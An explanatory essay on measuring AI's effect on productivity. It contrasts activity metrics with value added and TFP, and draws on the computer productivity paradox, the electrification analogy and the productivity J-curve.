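# Telling real productivity gains from apparent activity in forecasts of AI impact

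## What productivity measures, and how activity differs from it

Productivity is the quantity of goods and services that people produce relative to the labour, equipment and other resources they use. Over decades, it largely determines how much a country can earn from an hour of work. Generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request, spread through offices after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Economists have since tried to measure how much it raises productivity and to forecast future gains. Much of the early evidence consists of counts of people using the tools, documents written and code submitted. These counts are easy to collect, but a forecaster can learn little about productivity from them alone.

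A hypothetical consultancy has 100 staff who work a total of 200,000 hours a year. It sells $30 million of advice and pays other firms $10 million for software, travel and other supplies. The managers give everyone an AI assistant, and over the next year the staff write twice as many reports, but sales and hours stay the same. Has productivity risen?

On the standard definition, the firm's productivity has not risen, and it may have fallen. The firm adds $20 million of value to what it buys in, or $100 for each hour worked. If the assistant costs $200,000 a year as a bought-in service, value added drops to $19.8 million, or $99 an hour. A manager who counts reports would then see output double, even though value added per hour fell by 1%. The manager could reply that the new reports may be better than the old ones, or that without them the firm might have lost clients. Both replies are plausible,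 and much of the disagreement over AI and productivity is about the same questions on a larger scale.

### Output per hour, and what is left over

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. In the methods handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the output of the economy's large sectors as value added, which is sales minus the energy, materials and services that firms buy from others. It counts coffee breaks and machine downtime as hours worked, but not holidays or other paid leave.

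Statisticians at the Bureau of Labor Statistics can't add reports to haircuts and laptops directly, so they weight the quantity of each product by its price. That weighting is the main difference between real output and a simple count, which treats every report equally. A report adds to real output in proportion to what a buyer pays for it, so a report without a buyer adds nothing.

"Real" means that statisticians also strip out inflation. Dean Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) notes that US prices of computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1% rate in the third quarter of 2026. A seller whose revenue grew at that rate shipped no more equipment than before. The same adjustment accounts for quality. If this year's laptop costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast, statisticians treat some of the improvement as a fall in price, so real output rises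 even if the number of laptops does not.

The output of advice, care and teaching is harder to measure, because these services have no equivalent of processor speed to compare. A law firm might draft a contract in five hours instead of ten and bill for five at the same hourly rate. If the price index tracks the price of a contract, statisticians record that the price halved, real output stayed the same and output per hour doubled. If it tracks the lawyers' hourly rate, they record half the output from half the hours, and so no productivity gain.

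Labour productivity can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth not explained by growth in measured labour and capital. The Bureau's method goes back to the economist Robert Solow, and in growth rates it comes to this:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

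Suppose output per hour rises 2.5% in a year. Equipment and buildings per hour rise 3%, and capital earns 40% of income, so extra capital accounts for 1.2 points. If a more experienced and better-educated workforce accounts for another 0.2 points, TFP growth is the remaining 1.1%. This matters for AI because building data centres can raise a country's output per hour through the capital term, whether or not anybody has found a better way of working. TFP is also a leftover, so it combines any gains from AI with the effects of better management, economies of scale and measurement error.

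### From AI use to measured productivity

An activity metric is a count of effort, usage or volume that does not record what the work was worth. Documents and lines of code are examples. So are tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, which some companies use to rank their staff on leaderboards. Activity metrics have some use: if nobody touches the tools, AI cannot have raised anyone's output. But several steps lie between the tool and the statistic:

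AI use → activity → finished output → value for a customer → measured productivity

A worker who uses AI may save time without producing more. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Donghyun Suh and Samil Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Recent users said that AI had cut their working time by 3.8% on average. They also estimated their current output relative to a pre-AI level of 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was only 0.008, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure on the job. Both measures are workers' own estimates, however, and errors in either would pull the correlation towards zero, which could mask a modest link. The leisure explanation does fit the way statisticians count hours, because Suh and Oh asked about active time without breaks, whereas the US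 Bureau of Labor Statistics includes breaks. Someone who finishes the same work an hour early therefore raises measured productivity only if their recorded hours also fall.

The usual reason activity doesn't become finished output is that other people have to rework it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft staff what counts as good or bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Of those who answered, 187 people (18.9%) described AI as shifting work to the recipient rather than removing it, because the recipient had to check the claims, cut the padding or redo the work. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), software developers make the same complaint about reviewing colleagues' AI-assisted code. These complaints don't measure the hours spent on rework. A survey of 1,150 full-time US employees,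 reported by Fortune (2025), comes closer to doing so. It found that 40% had received "workslop", meaning low-quality AI-generated work, in the past month, and that they spent almost two hours dealing with each piece.

A rough calculation suggests that rework cancels only part of the time AI saves. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of US desk workers had received workslop and estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month, or about 1.3 hours a month averaged over all desk workers. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that AI saved 1.4% of all US working hours in late 2024, counting both users and non-users, or about 2.4 hours a month for a full-time worker. On these numbers, rework cancels around half the saving, and probably less, because desk workers use AI more than the workforce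 as a whole. The two surveys cover different people, and the bank has since revised its 2024 figures, so this estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

Average time per task can also fall while delays grow. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts, some of which contain errors that come back later as repairs. In a made-up example, tasks arrive at random, one every two hours on average, and each takes an hour by hand. With AI, checking a draft takes half an hour, but one draft in twenty has a mistake that the check misses and that takes six hours to fix. Average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 48. But by the queueing formula used in the paper, the average wait before anyone starts on a task rises from 30 minutes to 59, because each long repair holds up the tasks behind it.

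In this example, output per hour still improves because people spend fewer hours on each task, but the customer waits longer. If more than one draft in twelve goes wrong, the labour saving disappears too, because checking and repairing drafts then takes longer on average than doing the job by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that forecasters who multiply the share of tasks exposed to AI by the average time saved will overstate the gain wherever rework shifts labour instead of removing it. Their model is theoretical, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

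Finished output, such as a report that nobody reads, may have no value for a customer even if the customer has paid for it. If a consultancy sells an extra $1 million of reports to a manufacturer, the consultancy's value added rises by $1 million. Unless the reports help the manufacturer sell more or spend less elsewhere, its value added falls by the same amount because it has bought more services, and total value added across the economy does not change.

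Counting new books as output overstates how much readers gain from them, though the gain may still be substantial. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), whose study is included in Alex Imas's review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, found that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Yet the top thousand monthly releases in each category were better than before, and Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers could eventually gain 25–50% in consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay.

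Finally, customers can receive value that statisticians do not record. Gommers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either standard breast screening, with two readings of each mammogram, or screening with AI support. Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings (61,248 against 109,692) and found 76 more cancers (338 against 262), so activity fell while the work improved. A statistician who counted every screening as one unit of output would record the saved labour but miss the additional cancers found. If the screening took place in an American nonprofit hospital, even the saved labour would be missing from the headline productivity figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out government and nonprofit institutions because official estimates of their output rest mainly on what they pay their staff, which builds in little or no productivity growth.

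Activity overstates the productivity gain when saved time goes to leisure, work has to be redone, or reports go unread. It understates the gain when improvements in quality aren't recorded, so a forecaster cannot simply discount every encouraging number.

### What would have happened without AI

Anyone who says that AI raised productivity is comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI, even if they don't say so. If a recession cut the sales of the consultancy's rivals by a tenth, its flat sales may be a success, and the additional reports may have helped. If the rivals instead grew by a tenth without AI, the reports look more like a distraction.

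An experimenter can build a counterfactual by giving AI to some people at random and not others, and a survey researcher can ask workers to imagine one. The St. Louis Fed team asked users how many more hours they would have needed to finish last week's work without AI, and the answers averaged 5.4% of users' working hours. People can be bad at estimating how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Imas rightly calls the sample small, and the programmers used tools from early 2025 that are long out of date. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason to be careful with time savings that people report from memory.

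A whole economy has no control group, so economists compare its productivity with a past trend or an old forecast. Output per hour in US nonfarm business rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and at an annualised 3.6% in that quarter, as Newsroom America reported in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The yearly figure is 0.7 points above a baseline of 1.4% but only 0.1 points above a baseline of 2%, and AI is one of several possible explanations for the difference.

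The baseline should also include whatever AI has displaced. Baker argues that the AI boom is drawing resources such as construction workers away from other investment, some of which would also have raised productivity.

### Boom, delayed boom or hype

Forecasters care about these distinctions because the same early data are consistent with very different futures. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in another study that Imas reviews, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of their firms used AI, and over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. A sceptic takes this as proof of hype, because most firms use the tools and few report results. Someone who expects a delayed boom sees the normal early phase of a technology that firms have yet to reorganise around, and can cite Solow's 1987 remark that the computer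 age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. An optimist notes that the tools were much weaker at the start of those three years, and that the same executives expect a 1.4% productivity gain over the next three.

Commentators disagree about how much AI has raised productivity so far. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2026) holds that a productivity take-off is already visible in US data, and Jason Furman, previously sceptical, now thinks AI may be contributing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the effect small so far and think the recent pickup in productivity mostly predates generative AI, though they expect large and lasting effects. A writer at Tech Policy Press sees the claimed gains as hype in marketing, where people measure productivity in posts and clicks rather than sales,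 and doubts that the hours saved are worth much if they only add to the flood of content.

Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade. Over ten years, output per hour would rise by 31% at the higher rate and 15% at the lower one. People who believe in the boom expect growth near the higher rate from today. Those who believe in the delayed boom expect growth to start near the lower rate and speed up later, and those who think AI is hype expect it to stay near the lower rate. All three groups can expect heavy AI use in the meantime, so counting users, tokens or documents can't show which of them is right.

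## The computer productivity paradox, 1970s to 2000s

From the late 1970s, American companies spent billions of dollars on information technology, yet output per hour grew more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists named this puzzle the Solow paradox, after Solow's 1987 remark about the computer age. Some economists now apply the remark to AI, including Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*).

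Productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, and about ten years later it faded again. The Chicago economist Chad Syverson, or Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, gives these averages for US output per hour:

| Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |

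Output per hour doubles in 26 years if it grows 2.7% a year, and in 47 years if it grows 1.5%. The slowdown looked even deeper in the data economists had in the 1990s. Jack Triplett, a former chief economist of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported growth of 2.9% a year before 1973 and 1.1% after it. His paper *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998) put TFP growth at 1.9% and 0.2% for the same periods.

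The paradox combines two questions, why productivity growth slowed after 1973 and why it didn't recover as companies bought more computers. The economist Zvi Griliches thought the slowdown was a problem "but not a computer problem". Most of the explanations economists proposed account for one better than the other.

### Too few computers to matter

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve Board argued in 1994, and again in 2000, that nobody should have expected much from computers before the mid-1990s. Both times they used Solow's formula for splitting growth between labour, capital and TFP. In the first half of the 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year, but hardware earned only 1.4% of business income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about a quarter of a percentage point a year. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000),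 they added software and communication equipment and estimated a contribution of about half a point a year for both 1974–90 and 1991–95.

The calculation assumes that computers earn the same net return as other equipment. Their gross return has to be far higher because they lose value so quickly. Oliner and Sichel estimate that a personal computer had to earn 68% of its value in 1997: 30% to cover depreciation, 34% to cover the falling price of computers and 4% as the actual return. The contribution of hardware would be larger if computers earned more than that, but Triplett reports that when Oliner and Sichel tried higher returns in their 1994 work, it rose only from about 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4.

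This is probably the best explanation of why computers did so little before 1995, and it fits what happened next. In 1996–99 the contribution of information technology doubled to about 1.1 percentage points a year, and measured productivity growth rose too. The method produces a larger contribution whenever companies buy more equipment, so only the rise in measured productivity growth gives the explanation some support. The explanation does little to account for the slowdown after 1973, though. Oliner and Sichel attribute most of that to a fall in TFP growth that they don't try to explain.

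### Output that statisticians missed

Griliches suggested instead that any gains from computers might not appear in the statistics, because more than 70% of private computer investment went into trade, finance, property and other services, where output is hard to measure.

Banking shows how hard it is to tell real productivity gains from apparent activity. A cash machine transaction cost about half as much as one with a human teller, but customers made about twice as many transactions, so banks saved little. Customers gained convenience, which banks mostly gave away and statisticians did not count. Counting it would raise measured productivity. But when researchers tried better measures of what banks produce, they found total factor productivity (TFP) in banking falling during years when the official figure for output per hour was rising sharply.

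To explain the slowdown, mismeasurement must also have worsened, because a constant error would lower growth equally before and after 1973. The shift towards services, where output is hard to measure, could have made it worse. Hard-to-measure industries grew from about 50% of private output in 1947–69 to about 60% in 1969–90. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the economic historian Paul David estimates that this shift took only 0.13 percentage points off measured labour productivity growth, less than 12% of the slowdown. Triplett adds that the economy shifted towards services gradually, whereas productivity growth fell abruptly.

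Some economists pointed instead to the large number of new products. Triplett thought they should look at the growth rate rather than the number. If 10 of 100 products are new this year, there must be 11 new ones next year and 26 in ten years to keep the growth rate constant. The average American grocery store stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. More products were added in the second period than in the first, but the growth rate fell from about 6% a year to 3.5%. The same calculation applies to counts of AI-written books or apps.

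David replied that shops also drop old products, so what matters is the share of the stock that is new. By his rough figures, that share rose from about 9% to 46% in supermarkets between 1975 and 1992. Statisticians tend to add new goods to their price indexes late, after the steepest price falls, so faster turnover would make them understate output by more. Computers had helped speed up that turnover. I would not read the supermarket figures as a measure of lost productivity, and David doesn't use them as one. Triplett guessed that mismeasurement of services helped explain the paradox but was too small to resolve it.

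### Gains at other firms' expense

Computers may also have helped companies take business from one another. A stockbroker with better information can profit at the expense of one without it. Triplett cites work by Bresnahan, Milgrom and Paul, who concluded that better information in the stock market changed who received the gains but did not increase the total.

If this were the main explanation, companies with many computers would outperform their rivals while the economy as a whole did not gain. Evidence from individual firms fits the first part. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied large American corporations in the 1990s and found that computers seemed to earn much higher returns than other capital, which raised the opposite puzzle of why firms weren't buying more of them.

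David gives several reasons why the returns looked so high. Part of the excess covers computers' rapid loss of value, as in the 68% calculation above. Researchers also measured these firms' output in revenue, so a firm that took sales from a competitor would look more productive. And the firms with the most computers tended to employ better-educated workers, train them more and reorganise their work. When Brynjolfsson, Hitt and others allowed for these differences, most of the excess return disappeared.

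The preferred explanation in the firm studies is that computers paid off together with intangible capital, lasting assets such as redesigned processes and training, most of which national accounts do not count as investment. Investors seem to have agreed, since they valued computer-intensive firms at far more than the replacement cost of their buildings and machines. But well-run firms may have bought more computers, trained their staff better and earned more anyway. The firm studies make it hard to believe that computers were useless to the companies that bought them, but they can't show how much the whole economy gained.

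### From one shaft to a motor per machine

David's explanation, set out in a short 1990 paper, was that reorganisation takes time. He compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which spread across most industries and need complementary changes to raise productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network's retelling of David's argument, owners stacked the factory floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors still supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical power capacity in American manufacturing. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it did not pass half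 until the 1920s.

Many owners first put electric motors into their existing factories. Under group drive, they kept shafts and belts to distribute the power, so they paid for new equipment without changing the layout or how workers moved materials. The larger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Owners no longer had to arrange machines around a shaft, so they could redesign the factory. Electric drive reduced the energy needed to run machinery, but Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers it more important that manufacturers got more output from the same capital and labour. David found a strong association between unit drive and the surge in manufacturing TFP in 1919–29, about four decades after the first power stations.

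Simple algebra also helps explain the delay. If adoption of a cost-saving technology follows an S-shaped curve, firms switch fastest around the halfway point, so the yearly saving is largest at roughly that stage. Earlier switches have already lowered total costs, so each new saving is a slightly bigger share of what remains, which moves the peak a little beyond 50%. Computers supplied 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. David judged that computerisation in the United States in the late 1980s had reached about the same stage as factory electrification at the start of the century, and that it was therefore too early to be disappointed.

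Triplett rejected the comparison between computers and electricity. The price of computing power had fallen by a factor of more than 2,000 in about 45 years, and electricity had no comparable price decline. Because computing became cheap so quickly, firms replaced their calculators and punched-card sorters early and then moved on to less valuable uses. Triplett had to wait to use a computer as a graduate student, but by 1998 the one on his desk sat idle until he needed it. On this view, the most valuable uses came first, so waiting longer would not bring a second boom.

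David answered Triplett with the price of the services that users got from computers, including software. That price fell by 7.9% a year in 1987–93, compared with 7.0% a year for electricity in 1899–1948. They disagreed mainly about the value of a faster chip. Triplett counted the extra computing power, but David thought that bloated software had used up much of it before it could help anyone work faster.

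David's comparison was a good reason not to dismiss computers in 1990, but it was a poor guide to timing, and he warned against using it as one. He extrapolated that the computer share of equipment services was a little under 38% in 1997, so the American productivity pickup had begun well before that share reached half. He also stressed that firms can spend years on "blind alleys" and that nothing guarantees an eventual surge.

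### Where the gains of the 1990s arose

The pickup could have come from making computers or from using them. Oliner and Sichel estimate that growth in output per hour rose from about 1.6% a year in the first half of the 1990s to nearly 2.7% in the second. They credit almost half a percentage point of the increase to businesses having more information technology per hour worked, and another quarter of a point to greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them. Together these account for about two-thirds of the increase.

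Economists estimated the efficiency of chip and computer makers from prices. If a manufacturer's input costs are steady while the price of its product collapses, it must be getting much more out of the same resources, or it would go out of business. By this method, chip and computer makers, a tiny part of the economy, accounted for nearly two-fifths of all total factor productivity growth in nonfarm business in the late 1990s.

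Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, who has since bet with Brynjolfsson on future productivity growth, agreed about computer makers but not about computer users. He estimated that output per hour in computer manufacturing grew by 25.1% a year before the pickup and 35.1% during it, while the industry's share of output rose from 0.9% to 1.5%. The industry's contribution to overall productivity growth therefore rose from 0.23 to 0.53 percentage points.

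Gordon then argued that much of the remaining acceleration was temporary, because productivity tends to rise in a boom, and that some of it came from changes in how statisticians measured prices. After he removed both, the trend had improved by only 0.3 points, all of it from computer manufacturing. The many businesses that had bought computers showed no improvement in trend productivity. After the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised the national accounts in October 1999, Gordon recalculated the trend improvement as 0.5 points, of which 0.2 came from outside computer manufacturing.

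Gordon disagreed with Oliner and Sichel largely about how much of the boom would last, which neither side could observe in 2000. Assumptions mattered just as much to estimates of how much the use of hardware added to output growth in the late 1990s. Karl Whelan, a Federal Reserve economist, put it above 0.8 percentage points a year. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh got 0.36, partly because they defined output more broadly. Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve, got a negative number because he subtracted the disruption of installing new computers from the benefits.

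*Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) compared 387 American manufacturing industries by the share of their investment that went to computers. From 1980 to 2009, an industry one standard deviation above the average in that share gained about 10% per decade in output per worker relative to the others. But almost all of this came from the 28 industries that made computers. Without them, the gain peaked at a few percentage points in the late 1990s and had vanished by 2009.

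Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a measure based on 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, in 120 industries. Output per worker did rise faster in the heavy users during the 1980s and 1990s, but their output fell relative to other industries, and their employment fell even faster. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that these industries should have been expanding if technology was cutting their costs. Weak demand might limit sales, but it would not make the quantity sold fall. Unmeasured improvements in quality could make real output look too low, but the dollar value of sales fell as well.

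I think this is the strongest evidence against the standard story of the 1990s, though it covers only manufacturing. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the gains may have come in other sectors, or may have spread so widely that a comparison between industries would miss them. Offshoring could also produce a similar pattern. Triplett describes a toy company that used computers and cheap telecommunications to move its manufacturing to Asia. An industry full of such companies would have lower American output, far fewer American workers and perhaps higher output per worker. Some of the gain from computers would appear in other countries' statistics.

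### The slowdown after 2004

When productivity growth slowed after 2004, mismeasurement returned as an explanation. Smartphones and social networks were spreading quickly, and people spent hours a day on services that cost them little or nothing, so productivity might have been growing as fast as ever without the statistics capturing it. Syverson tested this idea in a journal article published in 2017.

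Syverson first calculated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics to explain the slowdown. If productivity growth had continued at its 1995–2004 pace, US output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. To account for that gap, the uncounted benefits people received without paying for them must have grown by $8,400 per person since 2004. A total of $8,400 in 2015 wouldn't be enough, because people already received some unpaid benefits in 2004.

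Syverson then checked the idea in four ways:

- At least two dozen other advanced economies slowed at about the same time. The size of a country's slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology it produced or consumed.
- Most estimates of what people gain from the internet beyond what they pay are less than a tenth of the missing output. The largest, which puts a generous value on the time people spend online, is about a third of it.
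- If the missing output came from the industries that make and service digital technology, their output per hour would have had to rise by 363% in 11 years.
- If companies were paying workers to make things that they then gave away, national income would exceed measured spending on output. It did, by about 0.4% of GDP a year, but the gap opened in 1998, when productivity was booming, and it came from high profits and not from wages.

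Syverson does not deny that free services have value, and he does not consider any one of these checks decisive. Together, though, the checks make it very unlikely that mismeasurement explains most of the slowdown. The first step is also useful for AI. If someone claims that AI's benefits are large but uncounted, a forecaster can calculate how many dollars per person would have to be missing, then ask whether users could plausibly be getting that much.

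Syverson's paper rules out one explanation for the slowdown but doesn't establish another. Gordon regards the faster productivity growth of 1995–2004 as a one-off. Syverson points out that the gains from electricity and the internal combustion engine came in several waves, so computers might bring another wave.

### What two past cases can teach a forecaster

People who predict a delayed boom from AI usually cite electricity and computers. Both show that a technology can be important and still leave national productivity figures flat for decades. Factory electrification took about 40 years to produce a productivity surge. Computers also took about 40 years counting from the first commercial machines, or about 25 counting from the microprocessor. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay.

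The 1990s also show how long economists can take to recognise a productivity boom. Productivity growth picked up around 1995. In January 2000, David reported that even the optimists among academic economists were mostly waiting to see whether the improvement was just cyclical. A month later, Oliner and Sichel attributed most of the improvement to information technology, but Gordon still disagreed. Someone who waits for experts to agree before changing a forecast could easily be five years late.

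Electricity and computers are also a biased sample, because economists study them for having succeeded. A technology that attracts investment, leaves productivity flat and then disappears does not become a famous paradox. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from those left out. Syverson (2018), in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, lists "false hopes" among the possible explanations for slow growth in a time of technological optimism, and notes that some past technologies have certainly disappointed. David likens the excitement about computers to the early atomic age, when enthusiasts promised electricity too cheap to meter, a promise that was never met.

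A made-up example shows how much flat productivity statistics should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new technology has a 50% chance of transforming the economy. Suppose also that 90% of transformative technologies have no visible effect on national productivity in their first ten years, that 30% still have none after 25 years, and that disappointing technologies never have one. The forecaster should then lower the probability only to 47% after ten flat years, but to 23% after 25.

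So a lack of early gains in the productivity statistics is weak evidence against a boom and no evidence for one. The percentages in the example are invented. Estimating real ones would require a list of all the technologies that businesses once bought with similar enthusiasm, including those they later abandoned, and not just the histories of electricity and computers.

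## Why measured productivity can dip before it rises

A company that takes staff off production for training makes less that month. Accountants record the trainees' wages as an ordinary cost, and nothing in the accounts shows that the staff can now do more. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this omission can distort a whole country's productivity statistics when a general-purpose technology arrives and firms spend heavily on intangible capital, such as training and redesigned processes. Measured productivity is too low while firms are building this capital, because statisticians miss part of their output, and too high once firms are using it, because statisticians then miss one of their inputs.

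The argument fits the long delays before factory electrification and computers raised productivity, but it is easy to misuse because anyone can call a disappointing result the bottom of a J-curve.

### A firm that redesigns its work

A hypothetical firm has no equipment, and its staff work 100 hours a year to make 100 units. In years 1 and 2 the managers move 10 of those hours to redesigning the work, so output falls to 90 units a year. From year 3 all 100 hours go to production again, and the new process lets the staff make 110 units a year.

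Measured productivity excludes the redesign. To find true productivity, an economist has to count the redesign as an output while the staff are creating it and as an input while they are using it. In each of years 1 and 2, the staff made 90 units plus part of a new process, which cost 10 units to create. With that part valued at cost, their output was still 100 units a year.

From year 3, the firm's new process loses value each year, as a machine would, and that loss counts as an input. If the process is obsolete after two years, the loss is 10 units a year and total inputs are 110. If it lasts ten years, the loss is 2 units a year and total inputs are 102. The table excludes interest.

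| Year | Units made | Measured TFP | True TFP if the process lasts two years | True TFP if it lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Measured TFP is the same in both cases up to year 4. But if the redesign lasts two years, it only just pays for itself and the firm is no more efficient than before, whereas if it lasts ten years, the firm is 8% more efficient. In both cases, the later overstatements add up to roughly the same amount as the earlier shortfalls.

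The overshoot applies only to TFP. Labour productivity counts only hours as input, so 110 units from 100 hours is a correct reading from year 3 onwards. The official figure for output per hour should be too low during the redesign and about right afterwards, as long as the firm doesn't start another redesign.

### The adjustment formula

For a whole economy it is easier to work with growth rates. In the first version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson derive the measurement error. For one kind of investment, such as software, it is:

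True TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (gI − gK)

- I is the quantity of software that firms buy in a year and z is its price, so zI is what they spend on it. Y is total output, which makes zI/Y the share of output spent on software.
- λ is what a unit of software is worth to a firm once it is up and running, including the training and reorganisation around it. If λ/z is 10, each dollar of software comes with nine dollars of uncounted investment.
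- gI is the growth rate of investment in software, and gK is the growth rate of the stock of software that firms already have.

With several kinds of investment, the errors add up. Suppose software spending is 2% of output and λ/z is 10. If software investment grows by 8% a year and the software stock by 5%, official TFP growth is too low by 9 × 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.54 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 3% while the stock grows by 6%, official growth is too high by the same amount. If λ/z were 2 instead of 10, the error would be only 0.06 points.

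The error disappears when investment and the stock grow at the same rate, however large the uncounted investment is. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2018 that research and development came with substantial intangible capital, but correcting for this barely changed TFP because companies had been increasing their research budgets steadily for decades.

This also limits how long the J-curve can explain slow measured growth. Suppose official productivity growth is 1.5% a year and someone claims that the true rate is 2.5%. Leaving aside the return on hidden capital already in use, uncounted investment must then rise by 1% of output every year, reaching 3% of output above its starting level after three years. If firms make this investment out of their own staff's time, the average full-time worker must spend over an hour a week more on training and redesign after three years,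 and four hours a week more after ten.

### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

Since accountants don't record most intangible capital, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use stock market values to estimate it. If investors price a company correctly, its market value reflects everything useful it owns, recorded or not. Economists can therefore compare companies to estimate how much market value goes with each extra dollar of a recorded asset. Anything above one dollar suggests that the companies also own something unrecorded.

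The 2018 version applied this to American listed companies from 1961 to 2017. Each dollar of total assets was associated with almost exactly a dollar of market value, and each dollar of accumulated research and development with $1.85 to $2.98, depending on the control variables. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no similar company data on software and hardware, so they tried a range of values for λ/z, guided by a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang. That study linked each dollar of computer capital to about $12 of market value, with a standard error of about $4, so anything from $4 to $20 is consistent with the data.

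In the published article, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level after correcting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software. If that gap opened over about 25 years, official figures understated TFP growth by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year. The estimate covers computers and software before generative AI, so it does not measure what AI has added.

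The 15.9% figure is uncertain because a company can be worth more than its recorded assets for reasons other than unrecorded capital, such as little competition or overexcited investors. The 2018 estimates for research and development also varied widely from year to year along with the stock market. Staff keep their training when share prices fall, so at least some of that variation must come from investor sentiment.

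The correction also fails to explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this in 2018 and found that corrected TFP also slowed, by more than the official series, because uncounted investment had been large during the boom of 1995–2004 too. They assumed that λ/z stayed constant, and a rise after 2004 would change the result. Even so, blaming a particular slowdown on hidden investment requires evidence that there was more of it than before.

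Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated how much hidden investment in AI it would take to explain the slowdown in US growth. GDP grew by 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 and by 2.17% in 2010–2017. At the earlier rate, it would have grown by $107 billion more in 2017. Companies' measurable investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016, so AI could account for the shortfall only if each of those dollars came with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They considered this plausible for 2017, but unlikely for earlier years, when companies spent far less on AI.

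### AI in American factories

The most detailed evidence on whether individual firms follow a J-curve with AI comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025) uses two large US Census Bureau surveys. One covers about 28,500 plants in 2021. The other covers about 55,000 firms, and the paper compares their AI use in 2017 with their performance in 2012 and 2017 and their growth up to 2021. The surveys took place before ChatGPT, so "AI" here means systems such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will fail.

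McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. This makes it less likely that AI users did badly simply because struggling plants were the ones adopting it.

McElheran and colleagues scored each business on how much AI it used. In 2021, plants with higher scores produced more, but mainly because they were larger. After controlling for size, industry, management, other software and equipment, the researchers found that a score one standard deviation higher went with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. When they compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2%.

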